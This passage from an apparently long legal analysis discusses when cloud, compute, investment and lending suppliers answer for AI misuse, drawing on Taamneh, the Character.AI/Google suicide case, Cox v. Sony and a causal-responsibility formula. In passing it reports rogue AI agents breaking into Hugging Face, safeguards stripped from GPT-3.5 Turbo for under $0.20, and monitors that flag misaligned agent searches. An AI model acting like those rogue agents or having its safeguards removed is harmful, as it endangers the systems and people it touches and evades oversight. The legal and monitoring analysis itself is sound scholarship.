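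In one claim, the family alleged that Google had approved ISIS videos for a scheme that shared advertising revenue with the people who posted them. They did not specify the amount of money or the number of accounts, or describe the videos. Payment records might have supplied the amount and the number of accounts, but the family would still have had to show that Google knowingly and substantially assisted the attack by sharing the revenue.

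On this reasoning, a cloud company that rents standard machines to anyone with a credit card is in much the same position as Twitter. The computing centre is a little more exposed to liability because it chose the start-up from among its applicants, though for a lawful purpose. The decision interpreted a terrorism law, so it doesn't settle every case. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities* notes that Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion, called it "narrow in important respects".

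### Google's chips and Character.AI

Two years later, a court in Florida distinguished supplying AI compute from providing Twitter's services. Megan Garcia had sued the company that made the Character.AI app, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's chatbots, died by suicide in 2024.

The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida describes Google's alleged role. It takes Garcia's allegations as true, as courts must at that stage. The founders had developed a chatbot model at Google, but in 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and started their own company. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud services, including AI chips, and received a convertible note from it, a debt that can turn into shares. On these allegations, Google was both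 a compute provider and a funder.

The court let two claims against Google continue. One was for aiding and abetting, which required actual knowledge; ignoring warning signs would not have been enough. Google's staff had studied the dangers of the earlier model, and the court thought this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. The court also distinguished Google's services from Twitter's because Google's were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had adapted them to this customer's needs.

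The other claim treated Google as the maker of a component. This kind of product liability doesn't require knowledge of the defect, so it avoids the hardest premise in the argument. It does require either that the component was defective or that its maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. The court relied on allegations that Google had contributed technology as well as machines. A cloud company that only rented out standard chips would be much harder to sue on this basis.

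Goldman, a law professor, points out in the critique *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google or the start-up might have fixed the problems staff raised in 2021, in which case the inference about knowledge would fail. NetChoice (2025), a technology industry group, argued in a joint brief with Chamber of Progress that the ruling exposed cloud companies to liability for ordinary business services, contrary to *Taamneh*. Google said that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it did not create, design or manage the app, according to Futurism.

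No court tested these claims against evidence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and the judge dismissed the case. The order therefore shows that a compute provider can face such a claim, but not that it would lose.

The Supreme Court took a narrower view of suppliers' liability in a March 2026 copyright case, *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally, and a jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. The court threw out the finding of liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a supplier is now liable for contributory infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or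 tailored its service to it.

"Tailored" means different things in the two cases. Google had allegedly adapted its service to a customer, whereas *Cox* requires a service adapted to the wrongdoing. If engineers at the cloud company had configured a cluster for the voice start-up, they would have tailored it to the start-up's work but not to fraud. Courts may not extend *Cox* beyond copyright, but if they did, suing a compute provider would become much harder.

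### Who could have stopped the calls

Of the four suppliers, the cloud company had the most control. It could have closed the account within minutes, at least until the start-up moved to its own chips.

The computing centre could have refused the application or cut off the free hours, but the start-up had taken the finished model elsewhere by the time of the first fraudulent call. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that under European data protection law, several organisations can share control of a chain of data processing, but they are not typically responsible for the parts before or after those they influence. By analogy, the centre should answer for how it vetted the application and not for the calls.

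The investor's director had one of the five votes on the board. The director could also have demanded information, resigned or gone to the police. Doing nothing might breach a director's duties, even if the other four directors would have outvoted any objection. The investor itself could have refused to put in more money.

The lender could have refused the loan, but once it had lent the money, it had less control than its claim on the chips suggests. Loan contracts often treat a serious breach of the law as a default, but seizing 200 chips could take months, and the start-up could move its model to rented machines in a day.

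American pollution law offers a precedent for how to treat lenders. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable for cleaning up a borrower's contaminated site if it had the capacity to influence how the borrower handled its waste. Banks objected, and in 1996 Congress protected lenders that don't take part in managing the site. Under a similar rule for AI, a lender would not be liable for holding chips as collateral, but it might be if it took over the chips after a default and kept the calls running.

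Cobbe and colleagues find that usually no single actor has overall control of an AI supply chain. Each company may know little about others even one or two steps away, a limit they call the accountability horizon. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that a small firm serving customers directly may lack the power or access to deal with the risks. Brown looks for the party best placed to fix a problem. That is a sensible way to assign future duties, but a party is not to blame for a harm just because it was best placed to prevent it.

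### Putting a number on each party's share

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes to calculate responsibility from causal contribution. A party's contribution, $\kappa$, is the amount by which the chance of harm would fall if its decisions had been absent:

$$\kappa = \Pr[\text{harm}] - \Pr[\text{harm without the party's decisions}]$$

A traced party bears a share of responsibility only if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen the harm. This test is meant to stop companies from escaping responsibility by staying ignorant, which the actual-knowledge standard allows. Those who should have foreseen the harm share responsibility in proportion to their contributions. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap and failed to.

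Suppose the voice fraud had a 60% chance of succeeding and also relied on another firm's software to fake the caller's number. There would have been no fraud without the start-up, so the start-up's contribution is 0.60. The chance of success would have been 40% without the software, so the software firm's contribution is 0.20. The cloud company's contribution depends on whether the start-up could have rented machines elsewhere. If the start-up had a 90% chance of finding another provider, the fraud's chance of success without this cloud company would have been 54%, so the cloud company's contribution is 0.06. The shares below assume that all three should have foreseen the fraud and that no share is left for institutions.

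| Party | Contribution if no other cloud was available | Share | Contribution if another cloud probably was | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 0.60 | 43% | 0.60 | 70% |
| Caller-number software firm | 0.20 | 14% | 0.20 | 23% |
| Cloud company | 0.60 | 43% | 0.06 | 7% |

The cloud company's share falls from 43% to 7% because of a fact about its competitors. The paper recommends holding other conditions fixed "where meaningful", but that doesn't settle which version to use. The choice matters a lot for compute and money, because both are usually easy to replace. Neither version is satisfactory. The first treats the cloud company as being as responsible as the fraudster, because the formula accounts for whether a party should have foreseen the harm but not whether it intended it. The second lets every supplier point out that somebody else would have done the same.

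The definitions also fix the ratios between the parties' shares but not the total they bear, since the institutions' share is whatever is left. The formula covers only parties that develop, deploy or maintain technical components, so it would not include the investor or the lender.

The paper calls $\kappa$ a theoretical anchor, and its preliminary experiments don't measure it. The researchers trained monitoring programs on records of AI agents attempting tasks from four benchmarks, including web browsing and customer service. The monitors had to predict from the early steps of an attempt whether the agent was about to fail, and all of them did much better than chance.

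Some of the monitors sort an agent's behaviour into a few states that people can read. In the web tests, a state described as a misaligned search query had a failure risk of 0.51 and appeared about a quarter of the way through on average, while a search specific to the task had a risk of 0.04. The paper attributes the misaligned search to the developer of the agent's search skill, who should have set its limits, but this attribution is a judgement. Measuring the developer's contribution would have required repeating the task without the developer's decisions.

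A failed task is also different from a harm. In the customer-service tests, one warning state covers agents refusing requests that company policy doesn't allow, such as adding insurance after a booking, even though refusing may be correct. The experiments are useful evidence that a monitor could interrupt an agent in time, but much weaker evidence that anyone can calculate blame.

### What would make each supplier liable

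On the facts given, probably none of the four suppliers would be liable for the voice fraud under the approach in *Taamneh*, but for each of them, one further fact could change that.

| Supplier | Weakest premise | A fact that could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Knowledge | Staff read a bank's letters about the fraud and helped the start-up to expand |
| Computing centre | Knowledge | A reviewer reported that the application was false, and the centre knowingly gave the hours for fraud |
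| Investor | Control | Its director planned the calls on the investor's instructions |
| Lender | Knowledge and control | It took over the chips after a default and kept the calls running |

Investigators would find these facts in letters, review reports and board minutes. The records of compute and money would contain almost none of them, but an invoice or loan file can show investigators whose correspondence to request.

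Being free of liability doesn't excuse a supplier from explaining itself. A public computing centre spends taxpayers' money, so a parliament or auditor can reasonably ask how it checked the application. A record of supply may be enough to make a party answerable in this weaker sense.

### Breaking a rule about records

A supplier can break the law without being liable for what its customer did. If a rule requires the cloud company to keep payment details for two years and it deletes them after one, it has broken the rule whether its customer was a fraudster or a charity. To make the company pay for their losses, the defrauded pensioners would have to prove something about its part in the fraud.

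In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court said that even a legal duty to cut off customers who misused the platforms would not have turned the companies' inaction into aiding the attack. *Cox* took a similar approach. Copyright law protects internet providers that meet certain conditions, such as having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that fails to meet them loses that protection, but it doesn't become liable for that reason alone.

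The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also regulates the supplier's own conduct. A company that supplies a data centre without the required licence breaks the rule by doing so, even if the data centre's customer never harms anyone. If the company has a licence and the customer later commits fraud, the rule doesn't make it answerable for the fraud.

Missing records can weaken a company's defence in court. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

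The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and components include digital services that a product needs to work. A lawyer could argue that this covers the cloud service behind a chatbot, at least if the chatbot's manufacturer built the service into the product, but the courts have yet to decide. Winning that argument would not help the pensioners, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses.

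### Recent suits and bills

The largest recent claim against an AI investor was dismissed without a decision on whether the investor was answerable. Elon Musk accused Microsoft of aiding an alleged breach of OpenAI's charitable trust by investing $13 billion in the company between 2019 and 2023, according to the Miami Herald. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his main claims too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury therefore never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The court dismissed the claim against Microsoft too, according to Fortune (2026). Even a ruling against Microsoft would have concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, not harm done by its models.

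Suits over rogue AI agents have focused on developers. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a non-profit's claim that OpenAI failed to control the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined in November, covers that break-in and other incidents. It names as defendants Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, two SpaceX companies and the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation controls OpenAI, so the plaintiffs followed ownership up one step. But the complaint does not name Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle or CoreWeave, which rent machines to the developers.

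US senators from both parties have also pressed to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A compute provider or investor that neither makes nor uses a model seems to fall outside that description.

### Does the trail lead to the richest party?

A critic could object that records of compute and money lead to whoever has the most of both. In the voice fraud, the start-up may have no money left by the time of a trial, while the cloud company can pay any judgment. Some legal systems make each liable defendant responsible for the full damages. Under that rule, a cloud company found 5% at fault for a $10 million loss could have to pay all of it if the start-up is bankrupt.

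The objection is right about the incentives. A rich defendant may also settle to avoid a trial, and then nobody learns whether it was culpable. Cobbe and colleagues warn that holding the wrong actors to account can defeat the purpose of accountability. The main protection is to require evidence of knowledge and control before treating a supplier as a wrongdoer. Resource records can also help a rich party. If the lender's file contains only repayment schedules and normal-looking accounts, that is evidence that the lender didn't know about the calls.

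It can be reasonable to make a rich party pay without blaming it. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has led some scholars to favour strict liability, which doesn't require fault, or enterprise liability, which falls on the business as a whole. Victims would be more likely to be compensated, and companies would have a reason to prevent harm. But a court would be deciding who should bear the cost of the fraud, and its judgment would not show that the cloud company had done anything wrong.

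### Small bills and grave harm

The opposite objection is that resource records draw attention to expensive systems when cheap ones can do serious harm. The intruder who attacked a hospital with a free model spent about $2,700 on rented chips, and researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20.

This is a serious problem for laws that set thresholds by compute, but not for the argument from supply to responsibility, since none of its premises depends on how much the compute cost. A company that rents out eight chips knowing that the customer will attack a hospital is more culpable than one that unknowingly rents $140 million worth to a fraudster. The 50,000 free chip-hours in the voice case were worth only about $100,000 at $2 each, but the start-up might never have had a model without them.

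A supplier that knew a customer's purpose may be just as responsible for a small sale as for a large one, but investigators will have far less evidence of what it knew. A $140 million customer leaves contracts and emails that show what the supplier knew, while a $2,700 customer may never speak to anyone at the company.
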